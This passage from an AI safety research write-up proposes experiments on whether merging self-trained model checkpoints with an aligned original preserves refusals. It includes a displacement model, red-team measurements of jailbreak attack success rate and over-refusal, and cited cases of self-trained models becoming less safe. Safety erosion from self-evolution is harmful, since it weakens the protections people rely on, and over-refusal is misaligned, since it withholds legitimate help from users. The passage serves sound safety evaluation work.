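No published experiment appears to have measured refusals after merging self-trained checkpoints. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* addresses a closely related question and proposes its own method for preserving refusals during self-training. The researchers expect further losses beyond their 500 training steps, although refusal rates had already levelled off by then.

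A suitable experiment would start from an aligned model and use a loop that produces a real gain in skill, such as self-play on coding problems. It would compare at least these versions:

- no merging
- one merge with the original model at the end
- a merge with the original model after every round
- a merge with the previous round's model after every round
- a restart from the original model each round
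- early stopping

Three rounds would be too few to distinguish the two anchors clearly. At λ = 0.5, the displacement model predicts a total displacement of 0.88u with a fixed anchor and 1.5u with a moving one after three rounds, compared with 1u and 5u after ten. The researchers should also measure the distances and the angles between successive updates to check whether assuming equal displacements is reasonable.

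After selected rounds, researchers would test models at closely spaced values of the interpolation weight λ for skill, attack success rate (ASR), over-refusal and fluency. They would need new jailbreaks for each merged model, and questions about ordinary work in the field the model was trained in. Distinguishing an ASR of 10% from one of 15% takes roughly 700 requests per model at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, and locating a sudden jump takes more. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the jump always occurs at the same λ.

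The comparison could also show whether merging every round improves the training data. In the displacement model, ten rounds with a merge after each one, using a fixed anchor and λ = 0.9, end 5.86u from the anchor. Ten unmerged rounds followed by one merge at λ = 0.586 end at the same distance. If merging every round produced a safer model with equal skill, the likely reason would be that safer models had written its training data.

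Some of this would need little or no new training. Yuan and colleagues' two Qwen models began as instruction-trained models, so anyone with the checkpoints could run refusal tests before and after each merge. *Your Agent May Misevolve* offers a larger model to test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model that became less safe after AgentGen training. A researcher could average its weights with those of its starting model. That would test only a single merge after training, but it would give a first measurement of R for a self-trained model with an aligned anchor.
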